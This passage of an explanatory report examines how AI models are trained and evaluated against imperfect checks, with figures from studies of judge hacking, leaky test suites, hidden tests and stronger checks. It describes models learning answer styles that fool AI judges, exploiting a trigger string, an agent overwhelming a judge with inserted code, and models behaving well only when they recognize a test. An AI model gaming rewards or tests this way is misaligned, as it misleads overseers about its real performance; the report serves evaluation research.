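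The effect was much smaller when the model could reason and was usually right. Its accuracy was 76 to 88 percent before training, and acceptance ended up only 9 to 13 points above accuracy. A model that makes few errors produces few wrong answers for the judge to accept. Zhou also got the effect without training, by picking the answer the judge rated highest, so some of it comes from selection alone.

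*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) made a similar comparison with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The model's accuracy stayed flat when the reward was a judge's approval and rose by 5.4 points when the reward was true correctness. In one case, the judge accepted a fluent answer that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. An even smaller model did not clearly improve with either reward, so the judge does not explain that result.

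### Training on test results

Training on weak tests is not always harmful. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 Python tasks. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from a larger set, about 100 per task. Zhang preregistered the main analyses and used the larger set to score both copies on new tasks.

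The weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 percentage points, but the two copies ended only 0.20 points apart on the new tasks. About half of the false passes Zhang inspected were wrong programs. They did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes, so the model had apparently not learned to exploit the gaps in the tests. Two other small models gave similar main results, but all the tasks were short and the training lasted only 400 steps.

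In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Gupta and Joshi review 58 studies of training with imperfect checks and argue that what matters most is whether the model can learn to trigger a check's mistakes. Random mistakes mostly slow learning down. But in one experiment they describe, the check also accepted any wrong answer containing the trigger "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. When another trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

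This helps explain why Zhang and Zhou got such different results. A gap in the tests for one programming task is of little use on the next task, while an answer style that persuades a judge may work on every question. But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few models had more than 32 billion parameters.

### When a model recognizes a test

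A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a test catches bad behavior 90 percent of the time when the model behaves as usual, but the model recognizes the test 80 percent of the time and then behaves well. The test's sensitivity is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 percent. A clean result then lowers a 30 percent probability of bad behavior only to 26 percent, compared with 4 percent if the model never recognized the test. Repeating the test helps little if the model can recognize it by the same clue each time. The clean result is still good evidence about how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

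### Hidden tests

Developers can keep the miss rate from rising by hiding some of their tests, so that an AI system cannot fit its output to them. The lookup table presented as a compiler shows why this is useful. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, agents passed nearly all the visible tests across 30 large programming tasks, but Claude Code's average score was 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests, depending on the search procedure. More searching did not reliably close the gap.

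Not all of this gap comes from fitting programs to the visible tests. Those tests checked one feature at a time, while the hidden ones combined several and were probably harder. An agent might build every feature of a database correctly and still fail to make them work together. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that a program can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones without any gaming. Whether or not the programs were fitted to the visible tests, a nearly perfect score on them was poor evidence that the software worked.

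Hidden tests lose their value if developers keep using the results to select or train the system. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a model in training can find a check's gaps through repeated rewards alone, without seeing the check's code.

### Fresh checks

A fresh check, one whose results played no part in choosing or training the output, adds another likelihood ratio to the calculation. Suppose that fresh tests also pass 20 percent of wrong outputs, independently of the original check. If an output that took five attempts passes them, the probability that it is correct rises from 21 to 58 percent. For an output that passed on the first attempt, it rises from 79 to 95 percent. But if the rater sends back every output that fails the fresh tests and waits for one that passes, those tests become part of the retrying, and the number of attempts matters again.

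A new judge may have the same blind spots as the old one. Zhou showed the trained model's answers to a panel of judges from three model families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three approved it. The panel's approval divided the odds of an error by 1.7 before training but by less than 1.2 afterward, although training had used only one of the judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found that models trained against one kind of AI judge learned to produce outputs that scored well with other judges on widely used benchmarks.

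Changing the procedure helped Zhou more than changing the judge. The judge accepted 72 percent of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2 percent when it had to commit to its own answer before using the model's. Committing first works only if the judge can solve the problem, as it usually could with grade-school math. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model will still accept the wrong answer.

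### Stronger checks

A stronger check lowers the miss rate on every attempt. If the check in the retry example passed 5 percent of wrong outputs instead of 20, an output that first passed on the fifth attempt would have a 52 percent chance of being correct instead of 21 percent.

Attempts to strengthen real checks have had mixed results. During training for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to overwhelm an AI judge by inserting strings of complex code. Adding a style check stopped this. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 to 9 points for a database but grew by 25 points for the C compiler. Zhang's larger test set removed the inflated reward but barely improved the model. Removing the inflation would still help a rater who needs to know how many programs really work.

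Strengthening a check can also lower its specificity. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which 62 percent of the replacement tests that AI models wrote were defective and rejected the known correct solution. Rejecting correct outputs does the most harm when there is no second attempt. In data that Iyengar analyzed, an AI check on single attempts at software problems lowered the share solved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent. Iyengar's method selected no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two and a stricter check for four or more.

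A team has to measure the miss rate again as the system changes, whichever of these it uses. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing a check on outputs from the model being trained, at the start and end of training.
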